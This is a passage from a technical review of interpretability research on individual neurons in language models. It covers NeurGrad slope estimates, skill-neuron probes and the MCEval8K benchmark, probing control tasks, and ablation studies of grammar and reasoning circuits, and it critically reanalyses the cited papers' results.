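NeurGrad is also fast. On Llama 2 7B it took an average of 0.16 seconds, compared with 19.3 seconds for integrated gradients. The gap is smaller in small models. In the Japanese version, integrated gradients took 134 times as long as a plain gradient on Llama 2 7B, but only 26 times as long on BERT base.

NeurGrad had the best correlation in every model, but integrated gradients had a smaller average error in three of the six models where the researchers could run both. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average error of integrated gradients was about half of NeurGrad's.

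The perfect score for Llama 2 70B is also somewhat suspect, because a few very large values can dominate a correlation. The plain gradient's average error in that model was about 130 times its error in Llama 2 7B, which suggests that the sample included some neurons with unusually large slopes. The scores for Llama models have also changed a lot between versions of the work. The 2024 report gave 0.977 for Llama 2 7B and 0.781 for Llama 2 70B, while the BERT scores have always been close to 1.

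In a more practical test, Zhao and colleagues used each method to choose 1, 4 or 16 neurons per prompt, then shifted them by up to 1 in the direction that should raise the probability of the right answer. Shifting the neurons chosen by NeurGrad raised that probability most in Llama 2 7B and both BERT models. Part of NeurGrad's advantage over integrated gradients comes from the test's rules, which let it choose both positive and negative neurons but limited integrated gradients to positive ones.

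### The sign puzzle

NeurGrad's success is odd because its correction should not be necessary. For small shifts, the measured slope should equal the gradient, whatever the sign of the activation. Zhao and colleagues define the NEG as the gradient when they explain why neurons are linear. Yet the plain gradient's correlation with the measured slopes was around −0.9 in BERT and close to zero in several Llama models.

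Curved responses cannot be the reason, because over 90 per cent of the neurons in those models had nearly linear responses. A simple mistake, such as taking the gradient of a loss that falls when the probability rises, cannot be the reason either, because it would reverse the sign for every neuron and make the correlation close to −1 in all seven models.

Rounding errors are another possible explanation. In 2026, a user of the forum for PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, described the same pattern in a Llama-style model. The thread's title begins *About the sign of gradients from token probability*. K. Frank replied that the signs of activations play no special role, and recommended repeating the measurement in double precision with smaller and smaller shifts until the slope settles. Double precision helps because rounding errors dominate when the shifts become too small. Rounding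 may well have weakened the correlations in the Llama models, where the slopes are tiny, but it adds noise in both directions, which would pull a correlation towards zero, not down to −0.9.

A better explanation is that the experiment shifted the absolute value of each activation and kept its sign. A shift of 2 would then move an activation of 1 to 3, and an activation of −1 to −3 rather than to 1. The measured slope would be the gradient for neurons with positive activations and the negative of the gradient for the others, which is NeurGrad's formula.

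This explanation accounts for the difference between the models. According to the 2024 report, activations in BERT base typically range from −0.17 to 4.83 but average −0.04. Since only positive values can be large, an average below zero suggests that most activations are slightly negative, so most slopes would be reversed. Because the gradients here average about zero, a correlation of −0.89 means that about 95 per cent of neurons have reversed slopes, counting neurons with larger gradients more heavily. In Llama 2 7B, the activations average zero, and a roughly even mixture of signs would produce a correlation near zero.

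Two other results also fit this explanation. First, integrated gradients correlate positively with the measured slopes in every model, including BERT, where the plain gradient has a strong negative correlation. In their usual form, integrated gradients start from an activation of zero and multiply the average slope by the activation, so their estimates already include the activation's sign. Second, an estimate with the right size but the wrong sign is off by twice its size, and in BERT base the plain gradient is off by 0.0061 on average, a little less than twice the average gradient of 0.0035.

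The data are also evidence against a variant in which the researchers multiplied each activation by some factor. The slope would then equal the gradient times the activation, so its size would depend on the activation's size. But in BERT base, NeurGrad matches the measured slopes with an average error of 0.000026 without using the activation's size.

Both earlier versions give the formula as the gradient times *minus* the sign of the activation. In BERT, where most activations are probably negative, that would leave most gradients unchanged. The estimate's correlation with the measured slopes would then be close to the plain gradient's, about −0.9, but the researchers report nearly 1. The 2025 paper omits the minus sign but contains the same BERT correlations as the 2024 report, so the researchers seem to have corrected a misprint rather than changed the experiment.

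Even so, the papers do not confirm this explanation. None of the three versions describes how the experiment treated negative activations, and phrases such as "increasing activations of positive neurons" suggest ordinary addition. Shifts towards zero combined with a gradient of the wrong sign would produce the same numbers. The code that Zhao and colleagues released should show which convention they used. Repeating the BERT experiment with the same amount added to every activation, regardless of sign, would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the plain gradient's correlation should rise from −0.89 to nearly 1.

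If the shifts changed the size of each activation, NeurGrad is the right estimate for that kind of change, and the plain gradient is the right one for adding a fixed amount. Using NeurGrad to choose directions for addition would then push every neuron with a negative activation the wrong way, and those could be about half the neurons in a Llama model. NeurGrad's advantage over the plain gradient in these tests would also come from how the researchers defined a shift. The finding that most neurons respond almost linearly would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the sign of the slope.

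### Shifting thousands of neurons at once

Edits often involve many neurons, so it matters whether their effects add up. Zhao and colleagues tested this in BERT base and Llama 2 7B, with groups of random neurons that doubled in size from 1 to 4,096. They shifted each neuron in the direction that NeurGrad gave for raising the probability of the right answer. If there is no interaction between the neurons, a shift of δ in all of them should have the effect

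predicted change in probability = δ × (|NEG₁| + |NEG₂| + …)

For shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes fell as the groups of neurons grew, but it was still at least 0.7 with 4,096 neurons, which is 11 per cent of the neurons in BERT base and about 1 per cent of those in Llama 2 7B. Larger shifts made the changes less predictable. With shifts of up to 2, the correlation for 4,096 neurons was a little over 0.5 in Llama 2 7B, while in BERT base it stayed above 0.8 in every test.

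These correlations show that the predicted and actual changes rise together, but not that they are similar in size. With an average slope of 0.0035 in BERT base, shifting 4,096 neurons by 0.5 should raise the probability by about 7. A probability cannot rise by more than 1, so the prediction must have been several times too large. The correlation could still be high because a curve that rises and then levels off can correlate well with a straight line.

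In Llama 2 7B, the sums stay within bounds because the slopes are small. The same shift in 4,096 average neurons would raise the probability by a few tenths of a percentage point, and the researchers report noticeable changes only when shifting more than 1,024 neurons. A large effect would require neurons with unusually large slopes or larger shifts, and larger shifts make the result harder to predict.

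Zhao and colleagues attribute the relationship's linearity to the first-order Taylor approximation, which holds close to the starting point, even though their title calls the relationship "global". In support, they observe that linearity weakens with larger shifts and larger groups of neurons. They add that larger models are more linear because each neuron has less influence, but this trend is not consistent. The share of linear neurons is lower in Llama 2 70B than in Llama 2 7B, and lowest in Qwen2.5 7B.

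The slopes also vary from prompt to prompt. A neuron that makes "Tokyo" more probable in one sentence may do little in another, or make the right answer less probable. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the use of NEGs for adjusting a skill, because a skill has to work on many different inputs. They did not try to adjust one, and instead trained classifiers to test whether the slopes follow patterns that hold across a whole task.

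## Experiments that predict answers from neurons

Researchers trained classifiers on the internal values of language models years before Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on gradients. The best-known early result came from a network that was not a transformer.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network reads a text from start to finish and keeps updating a memory of fixed size. This network's memory had 4,096 entries, called units, which have no exact counterpart among a transformer's MLP neurons. The network learned only to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, and had no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

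After training, the researchers fed the units' final values into a logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability. They trained it on labelled reviews with an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and so pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. According to OpenAI's own account of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them was highly predictive of sentiment. A single cut-off on this unit's value gave the right label for 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units together.

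Radford and colleagues then had the network write reviews while they held the unit at 1 (positive) or −1 (negative). Most of the reviews had the matching tone, but some were mixed, such as a "negative" review that praises the product before complaining that it is hard to attach to a crib. The experiment is good evidence that the unit influences the text. However, the researchers printed random samples without counting how often the tone matched, and they did not test other units, so the experiment does not show how strong the influence is or whether other units could do the same.

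They also concluded that this one unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found otherwise in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. On a set of one-sentence film reviews, a classifier scored 91.76 per cent with all the units, 88.52 with only the sentiment neuron and 91.87 with all the others. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random groups of 100 units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. That test compares 100 units with one, but the result of removing the sentiment neuron is hard to dispute. The classifier did not need it because other units held the same information.

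However, Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron only from the classifier's input, not from the network, so their result doesn't show whether the network could still write a consistently negative review without it. They also found that the units' final values depend heavily on how a text ends. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every short review cut the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent.

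In transformers, researchers have found sentiment in a combination of values rather than in a single one. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, looked for a direction in the running state, meaning a fixed set of weights, one per entry, that turns the state into a sentiment score. They needed only thirty positive and thirty negative adjectives to find one, and the result held across five families of models. They then tested whether Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, uses the direction to classify film reviews. They took reviews it had classified correctly and removed the direction from the running state at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent, where chance is 50. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 per cent, which suggests that the model partly stores a phrase's sentiment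 at the punctuation mark after it.

An earlier version of the paper, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), adds that removing random directions changed the results by less than 1 per cent, and that the sentiment directions were not confined to a few entries of the running state. The researchers focused on attention heads and left the role of MLP neurons largely unresolved.

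### Skill neurons

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, did search the MLP neurons, and they introduced the term "skill neuron". Their model was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They first adapted it to each task by prompt tuning, which places some trainable vectors in front of the text and adjusts only those vectors, so the model's own weights stay as they were. Then they read every neuron's activation at the positions of the added vectors and scored it as follows:

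baseline = the neuron's average activation over the training texts

accuracy = how often "above the baseline" goes with one label and "below" with the other, on new texts

predictivity = accuracy or 1 − accuracy, whichever is larger

If the rule is right for only 12 per cent of the texts, the neuron's predictivity is 0.88, because the reversed rule would be right for the other 88 per cent. For each of five separately trained prompts, the researchers took the neuron's highest score across positions, then averaged the five scores.

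The researchers used three sentiment tasks, two inference tasks and two topic tasks. On five of the seven, the best single neuron came within half a percentage point of the whole prompt-tuned model. For IMDB reviews, the neuron reached 92.0 per cent and the model 91.6. The other two tasks had three possible labels, so the researchers trained a small classifier on the best neurons for each distinction. The classifier reached 74.7 per cent on entailment, compared with the model's 76.8, but only 56.0 on the sentiment of tweets, compared with the model's 70.0.

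Choosing the best of thousands of neurons would produce some good scores by luck. To check for this, Wang and colleagues repeated the search in a copy of the model with random weights and random prompts, where the best neurons reached 58.0 per cent on IMDB. The best neurons in the trained model reached 76.7 per cent, also with random prompts. Luck therefore explains only a small part of the result, and much of the information must come from the model's original training rather than from prompt tuning.

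To find out whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers added random noise to their activations. Accuracy fell much further than when they added noise to randomly chosen neurons. The neurons were also somewhat specific, since adding noise to the best neurons for film reviews hurt performance on tweets more than adding it to the best neurons for unrelated tasks. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, replicated the main findings in RoBERTa and extended them to T5, a model from Google. They set the activations to zero instead of adding noise, and skill neurons again mattered more than random ones. In T5, though, many randomly chosen neurons are already inactive, so switching them off changes nothing, and the comparison exaggerates the importance of the skill neurons.

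A neuron could have high predictivity without the model relying on it. Ackermann and Ohmer also used adversarial texts, which are slightly altered to mislead models. RoBERTa's accuracy on three sets of these texts was between 37 and 45 per cent, but almost every neuron had a higher predictivity than that. This is partly because predictivity cannot be below 50 per cent, but the best neurons also had higher plain accuracy than the model, so the model answered wrongly even though the information was present in the network.

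The most predictive neurons also tend to be in the upper layers, where they may only pass on an answer that earlier layers have computed. Disturbing such a neuron would affect the model's output, but calling its contribution a "skill" would be an overstatement.

### MCEval8K and its three probes

Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to slopes in larger models. Their 22 tasks form a benchmark called MCEval8K, in six groups:

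| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Linguistic | parts of speech, phrase types, named entities, grammatical errors |
| Content classification | sentiment of film reviews, news topics, star ratings of products |
| Inference | entailment, paraphrase, likeliest continuation of a scene |
| Factuality | fact-checking, general facts, commonsense questions, dated facts |
| "Self-reflection" | hallucinations, toxicity, stereotypes |
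| Multilingual | language identification, and versions of four other tasks in five languages |

In the grammar task, the model chooses the acceptable sentence from a pair. In the entailment task, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most tasks have 6,000 questions for training, 1,000 for tuning the probe and 1,000 for the final test.

For each question, the researchers used NeurGrad, their fast method for estimating a neuron's slope, to estimate every neuron's slope for each possible answer. They built three probes from these estimates. The first, a sign vote, records whether each neuron's slope for the correct answer is usually positive or negative in the training questions. It ranks the neurons by consistency, and on a new question each selected neuron votes for every answer whose slope has that neuron's usual sign. The second, a magnitude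 vote, uses neurons whose slope is consistently the highest, or consistently the lowest, for the correct answer, and each votes for the one answer that fits its pattern.

Suppose that a probe uses three neurons to decide whether a film review is "good" or "bad". In training, the correct answer usually had a positive slope, and the higher of the two, for neurons A and B. For neuron C it usually had a negative slope, and the lower of the two. A new review gives these slopes:

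| Neuron | Slope for "good" | Slope for "bad" | Sign vote | Magnitude vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | −0.03 | good | good |
| B | −0.01 | 0.02 | bad | bad |
| C | −0.03 | −0.01 | both | good |

The sign vote is tied at two each because neuron C's slopes are both negative. The magnitude vote goes to "good" by two to one. Despite its name, the magnitude vote uses only the order of the slopes, so neuron A's larger values count no more than neuron B's.

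The third probe is a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to individual neurons, such as which answer has the highest slope for neuron 812, and the result of each test determines the next one. The forest then predicts the answer that the most trees chose. Unlike the other two probes, a forest can use combinations of neurons, for example by using one neuron's prediction only when another neuron's prediction matches it.

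The table gives percentages of correct answers for Llama 2 7B on three tasks, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

| Task | Chance | Model's own answers | Sign vote | Magnitude vote | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 50.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Grammatical errors | 50.0 | 50.6 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Entailment | 33.3 | 51.0 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 68.3 |

The probes are no more accurate than the model on sentiment, but the votes are far more accurate on grammatical errors, where the model's own answers are barely above chance.

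The forest's perfect score on grammar is hard to believe. It also scored exactly 100 per cent on seven other tasks, including predicting how many stars a customer gave a product from their review, which depends partly on the customer's taste. A forest with no limit on its depth can memorise its training questions, so an overlap between training and test questions would explain these scores, although the paper doesn't mention one. On the 14 tasks without a perfect score, the forest beat both votes on ten. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the interplay between neurons is crucial to representing a skill. That may be right, but the forests also used between about 14,000 and 106,000 neurons, while the votes used at most 8,192, so some of the advantage could come from using more neurons.

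### Activations against gradients

The researchers compared the magnitude vote with probes on activations, built with Wang and colleagues' method, on one task from each group. These are the percentages for Llama 2 7B:

| Task | Model's own answers | Activation probe | Gradient probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 36.1 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| News topics | 58.8 | 84.9 | 70.2 |
| Paraphrase | 52.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
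| Commonsense questions | 61.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Hallucinations | 52.0 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| Multilingual facts | 60.8 | 62.2 | 63.7 |

Each method did better on three tasks, but the largest gap by far was on news topics, where activations did better. With 1,000 test questions, a score near 60 per cent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most of the other gaps are too small to mean much on their own.

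Zhao and colleagues ran the same comparison on three more models, which makes 24 pairs of scores. Activations scored higher in 15 and gradients in 8, with one tie. They note that gradients tended to score higher on commonsense questions and multilingual facts, and suggest that models learn simple linguistic knowledge thoroughly in training but complex knowledge less so, leaving more for gradients to capture. They did not test this explanation, and in Qwen2.5 7B activations scored slightly higher on both tasks.

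They also argue that a neuron's activation can separate only two groups of texts, whereas gradients give a different number for each possible answer and should therefore suit tasks with many answers. But on the news task, which has four possible answers, activations predicted better than gradients in all four models, by 7 to 15 points. Gradients are not the better predictor in general. Their practical advantage is that they refer to a particular answer, which activations do not.

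Even this comparison does not fully separate the two kinds of information, because NeurGrad multiplies each gradient by the sign of the activation. If a neuron in the last layer raises the score of "yes" relative to "no" whenever its activation rises, its plain gradient for "yes" would be positive on nearly every question, so a vote based on that sign would hardly ever change and would be useless. The NeurGrad estimate turns negative whenever the activation is negative, so the neuron's vote depends on whether its activation is above zero. This is Wang and colleagues' rule with zero in place of the neuron's average. In earlier layers the gradient's own sign can also change from text to text, so the estimate mixes both kinds of information. A probe trained on plain gradients would show how much the gradients themselves contribute, but Zhao and colleagues do not report one.

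### From prediction to skill

If particular neurons represent a skill, other neurons should represent it less well. Zhao and colleagues tested this by ranking all the neurons in Llama 2 7B and building a separate magnitude vote from each successive group of 64. Accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked groups did better than chance. They infer that skill neurons are widely distributed and can substitute for one another.

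The same result weakens any claim about where the skill is located. If almost any 64 neurons can predict the answer to some extent, the success of the top 64 is poor evidence that the skill resides in them. Voting also makes weak predictors look stronger than they are. If 65 neurons were each right 52 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 63 per cent of the time. Real neurons share many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but the group's accuracy is still poor evidence of how well any one neuron predicts the answer.

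For similar reasons, the small number of neurons a probe needs does not measure how compactly the model stores a skill. Most magnitude votes worked best with 256 neurons or fewer, which the researchers describe as efficient. But a small group of neurons can be enough to predict an answer even if those neurons have no special role in the skill. Donnelly and Roegiest had already shown this for sentiment, using random groups of 100 units.

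Another test was whether a probe survives a change of prompt. Zhao and colleagues wrote the paraphrase task in 12 ways, varying the instructions, the solved examples and the answer words. They took a probe built on one version, X, and applied it to another, Y:

robustness = (accuracy on Y of the probe built on X − chance) / (accuracy on Y of the probe built on Y − chance)

If the probe built on Y scores 82 per cent and the transferred one 66, with chance at 50, the robustness is (66 − 50)/(82 − 50), or 0.5. Robustness stayed near 1 when only the instructions or examples changed, but dropped sharply when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "a" and "b". Recognising a paraphrase takes the same skill whichever words are used to answer, so these probes must depend at least partly on the answer words. This makes sense because each slope refers to a particular token.

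Wang and colleagues' activation rankings were more stable when the answer words changed. When they retuned the prompts with random words as labels, the rankings of neurons had an average correlation of 0.87. The two tests differ, though, because Wang and colleagues made a new ranking for each set of words, while Zhao and colleagues kept the old probe. It would be useful to train the gradient method on the new answer words and check whether it selects the same neurons.

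Some other patterns come from the way probabilities work. On the paraphrase task, 97.2 per cent of neurons had slopes of opposite sign for "yes" and "no", and the two sets of slopes had a correlation of −0.9996. Zhao and colleagues read this as strong polarity in the neurons, but the formula for probabilities produces opposite slopes whenever two answers share nearly all the probability. The two voting methods then become almost the same test, because the answer with the positive slope also has the higher slope. With solved examples in the prompt, the methods scored within 0.3 percentage points of each other on all six tasks with two possible answers.

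Adding those solved examples made the slopes 5.36 times larger on average across the 22 tasks, which the researchers took as a sign that examples activate skill neurons. A simpler possible explanation is that the examples only teach the model to reply with one of the listed options. Because a probability's gradient is proportional to the probability itself, this would increase the slopes for those options for every neuron, including neurons unrelated to the task.

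### Control tasks and the missing baseline

A probe has its own training, so a good score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. No language model could have learned these tags in training, and the only way to get them right is to memorise them word by word. They then defined

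selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy on real tags was no better evidence about ELMo, because it could learn random tags almost as well. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a standard check in their 2026 survey.

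Critics have found two weaknesses in the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language to be a fair comparison, since a lookup table of words and tags could solve it with no learned parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes an experiment in which accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the underlying model had random weights. The control score therefore depends on how clearly the model represents each word's identity, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. This makes selectivity more useful for comparing probes on the same model than for comparing models.

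The method also needs adapting for tasks about whole texts. Film reviews rarely repeat, so if each review had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new reviews. The control score would then stay at chance however much the probe could memorise. The random labels would have to depend on something that recurs, such as the first word of the review. Zhao and colleagues report no control tasks, even for parts of speech, where the original method would work almost unchanged.

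A more serious problem with comparing the probes to the model is that the probes learned from thousands of labelled questions, while the model's answers came straight from its probabilities. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B scored 50.0 per cent on both grammatical errors and paraphrase, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer every time.

Such a model may still distinguish the two cases. Suppose that the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" is −1 for paraphrases and −3 for other pairs of sentences. The model always answers "no" and is right half the time. A classifier given only this difference, with a cut-off at −2, would be right every time without using any neurons. In the stereotype task, an extreme case, the model scored 10.4 per cent with examples in the prompt, far below the 33.3 per cent expected from random guessing. It must therefore have been distinguishing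 the options and systematically choosing a wrong one. Any trained classifier could learn to correct for that error.

Correcting a model's outputs can raise accuracy substantially without looking inside the model. *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration* (2024) applies a linear adjustment to the answers of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On the news-topic task, accuracy without examples rose from 44.3 to 65.7 per cent, and the average over seven tasks rose from 47.8 to 60.2. The magnitude vote, which does require looking inside the model, raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the same news-topic dataset from 49.5 to 69.0 per cent, also without examples. The two gains are about the same size, though the models and prompts differ.

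The right baseline is therefore a classifier trained on the logits of the possible answers, using the same labelled questions as the probe. If the probe still did better, the neurons would hold information about the task that those logits lack. Zhao and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing, the model's own answers and activation probes, but not with such a classifier. So the jump from 50.6 to 83.3 per cent on grammatical errors could come from knowledge that doesn't show in the model's answers, or from training that corrected a simple bias towards one answer. Comparing model sizes gives some evidence but doesn't settle the question. On paraphrase, the gradient probe beat Llama 2 7B's own answers by 29 points but Llama 2 70B's by only 7, because the larger model's own answers were much better.

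## Experiments that switch off neurons for grammar and reasoning

Researchers test whether a model relies on the neurons that predict an answer by ablating them, which means replacing their activations, and checking which answers change. A neuron always has some activation, so researchers must choose a replacement value, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

### Three ways to remove a neuron

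Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a collection of texts. Counterfactual ablation, also known as activation patching, sets it to the neuron's activation on the other text of a minimal pair.

The neuron from the earlier example has an activation of 2 after "The parents" and −1 after "The parent". The difference between the logits of "are" and "is" starts at 1 after "The parents", and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to it.

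| Ablation | New activation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Counterfactual | −1 | −0.2 |

Only counterfactual ablation changes the answer to "is", because it adds evidence for the singular. The other two ablations only remove evidence for the plural.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn against zero ablation. Activations are seldom zero, so setting them to zero can put the model into a state unlike any it normally reaches. If accuracy then falls, the neuron may have been important, or the unusual value may have disrupted the later layers. Mean ablation is less disruptive but has a similar weakness. In the example, the neuron's average activation is 0.5, but its activation is not 0.5 on either text.

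Counterfactual ablation uses only values that the neuron actually takes, although changing many neurons together can still create a combination that no text would produce. It also misses a neuron that the model needs to answer if the neuron has the same activation on both texts, because swapping equal values changes nothing.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Damage after an ablation is evidence that the model needs the ablated neurons, but other neurons may be just as necessary. Researchers therefore also run the opposite test, in which they keep the chosen neurons and ablate the rest. They call a set of components that is meant to account for a behaviour a circuit. Arora and colleagues evaluate circuits with two formulas, where the score is the average difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms:

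faithfulness = (score with only the circuit intact − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

completeness = (score with only the circuit ablated − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the fully ablated model scores 0. If the circuit alone scores 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model scores 0.8 without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.2. Faithfulness can exceed 1, which Hanna and colleagues take as a sign that the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

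Completeness is useful because a model can have backups. In the earlier example, the output was the larger of two neurons' contributions, 3 and 2.9. A circuit with only the first neuron has a perfect faithfulness of 1, since the output is still 3 without the second neuron. But its completeness is 0.97, almost the worst possible, because removing the first neuron only lowers the output to 2.9.

### Verb agreement with about 200 neurons

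The search for agreement neurons began before transformers became standard. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2019, when Lakretz and colleagues used ablations to identify units responsible for number agreement in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

Arora and colleagues looked for such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. For each of their four sentence types, they scored the neurons on 300 minimal pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, and used mean ablation to test the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

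Circuits made of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of entries of the MLP's output, which many earlier studies had used. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. With RelP, the single-pass method described earlier, this difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

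This is much stronger evidence of localisation than a successful probe. Zhao and colleagues could predict answers even from the neurons they had ranked lowest, which suggested that almost any group of neurons would allow such predictions. For verb agreement, the hundreds of thousands of neurons outside the circuit could not compensate for the loss of the 200 inside it.

The claim has limits. The circuits contain only MLP neurons, so the attention heads, which carry information from the subject to the place where the verb should appear, apparently kept working as usual. The test sentences also followed the same templates as the sentences used to choose the neurons. Even a small set of neurons can be hard to understand. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed roughly 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 0.8.

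*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that ablating key part-of-speech neurons in Llama 3 has large effects. For verbs, a word's part-of-speech tag changed 46.3 per cent of the time after ablating key neurons and 4.5 per cent after ablating random ones. For nouns, the figures were 22.3 and 4.9 per cent. Random neurons are a useful baseline for the size of an effect, but showing whether the verb neurons matter more for verbs than for nouns requires a comparison between skills.

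### Localisers for language and reasoning

Neuroscientists commonly find the brain's language areas by recording activity while people read sentences and lists of made-up words, then looking for places that respond more to the sentences. They call this contrast a localiser. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied it to language models by selecting the units whose activations differed most between the two kinds of text. Setting these units to zero harmed performance on language tasks more than zeroing the same number of other units. Their attempts to extend the method to reasoning had mixed results.

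Hanna and colleagues doubt even the result for language. Some units in language models have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a method that looks for large differences in activation is likely to pick them. Storing these outliers' values less precisely can ruin a model's performance, so setting them to zero could cause severe damage whatever their role in language. A comparison with randomly chosen units does not rule this out, because few of those units are outliers.

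Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a localiser to test whether different kinds of agreement depend on the same units. They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their units were entries of the running state rather than MLP neurons. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1 per cent of units whose activation size at the last token differed most reliably between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

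The selection was consistent. Two halves of the sentences for the same phenomenon picked out sets that shared between 63 and 95 per cent of their units. When the researchers divided grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups instead, the shared portion was only about 1 per cent, so units with large values do not keep appearing in the selection whatever the contrast. The main finding was that types of agreement had units in common:

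| Compared with other phenomena | Average share of selected units in common |
|---|---|
| Within determiner–noun agreement ("this boy", "these boys") | 68.9% |
| Within subject–verb agreement | 40.3% |
| Within anaphor agreement ("Katherine … herself") | 23.1% |
| Between different types of agreement | 15.3–23.2% |
| Between agreement and other grammar | 5.7–8.2% |

Some of the units shared between types of agreement may respond to more than agreement. As a control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. They found that 13.3 per cent of the agreement units also responded to this change, not far below the overlap between different types of agreement. The overlap was smaller across languages. In the Gemma model, agreement units overlapped by 10 per cent between English and Russian, and by 2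 per cent between English and Chinese.

The ablations give only moderate support for a causal role. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. When the researchers ablated 5 per cent of the units instead of 1 per cent, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy hardly more than ablating random ones (15.2 points compared with 12.7).

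They also report a mean ablation, in which the gap was smaller, at 7.9 points against 5.8. Mean ablation usually replaces each unit with its own average, but they replaced every selected unit with one shared number, the average over all units in all layers. In five of the seven models that number was almost zero, so the test largely repeated the zero ablation in those models. The larger effect of random units must have come mostly from the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma.

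Localisers have worked less well for reasoning. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. They looked for units for reasoning about other people's minds by contrasting ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, and for units for mathematics by contrasting hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They then set the top 1 per cent of units to zero and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing random units and the units that had responded least.

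Switching off the top units did not do significantly more damage on any of the six benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems, switching off the least responsive units did significantly more. Switching off the mathematics units also harmed reasoning about minds more than switching off the units selected for reasoning about minds. This may be partly because hard and easy sums both require arithmetic, so subtracting one response from the other might exclude the neurons that do the arithmetic and leave those that respond to longer numbers. Ten stories of each kind is also a small sample for choosing among so many units.

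### From responses to gradients

A localiser looks for units that respond to a difference between texts, whether or not the response affects the answer. Gradients help show how units affect the answer. Song, He and colleagues (2024), in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, proposed an early gradient-based method for finding neurons specific to a task. Leng and Xiong, in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, likewise computed gradient attributions on each task's data, then deactivated the high-scoring neurons and ran fine-tuning experiments. They conclude that these neurons are highly correlated with the task and call them task-specific. However, high correlation with one task doesn't show that a neuron is specific to it, because the neuron could matter just as much for other tasks.

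In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026), Li, Pang and colleagues criticise methods of this kind for considering only neurons that support the right answer and for treating abilities separately, even though many tasks use several at once. The first criticism also applies to the largest study of grammar and reasoning so far.

### Grammar against reasoning in 46 tasks

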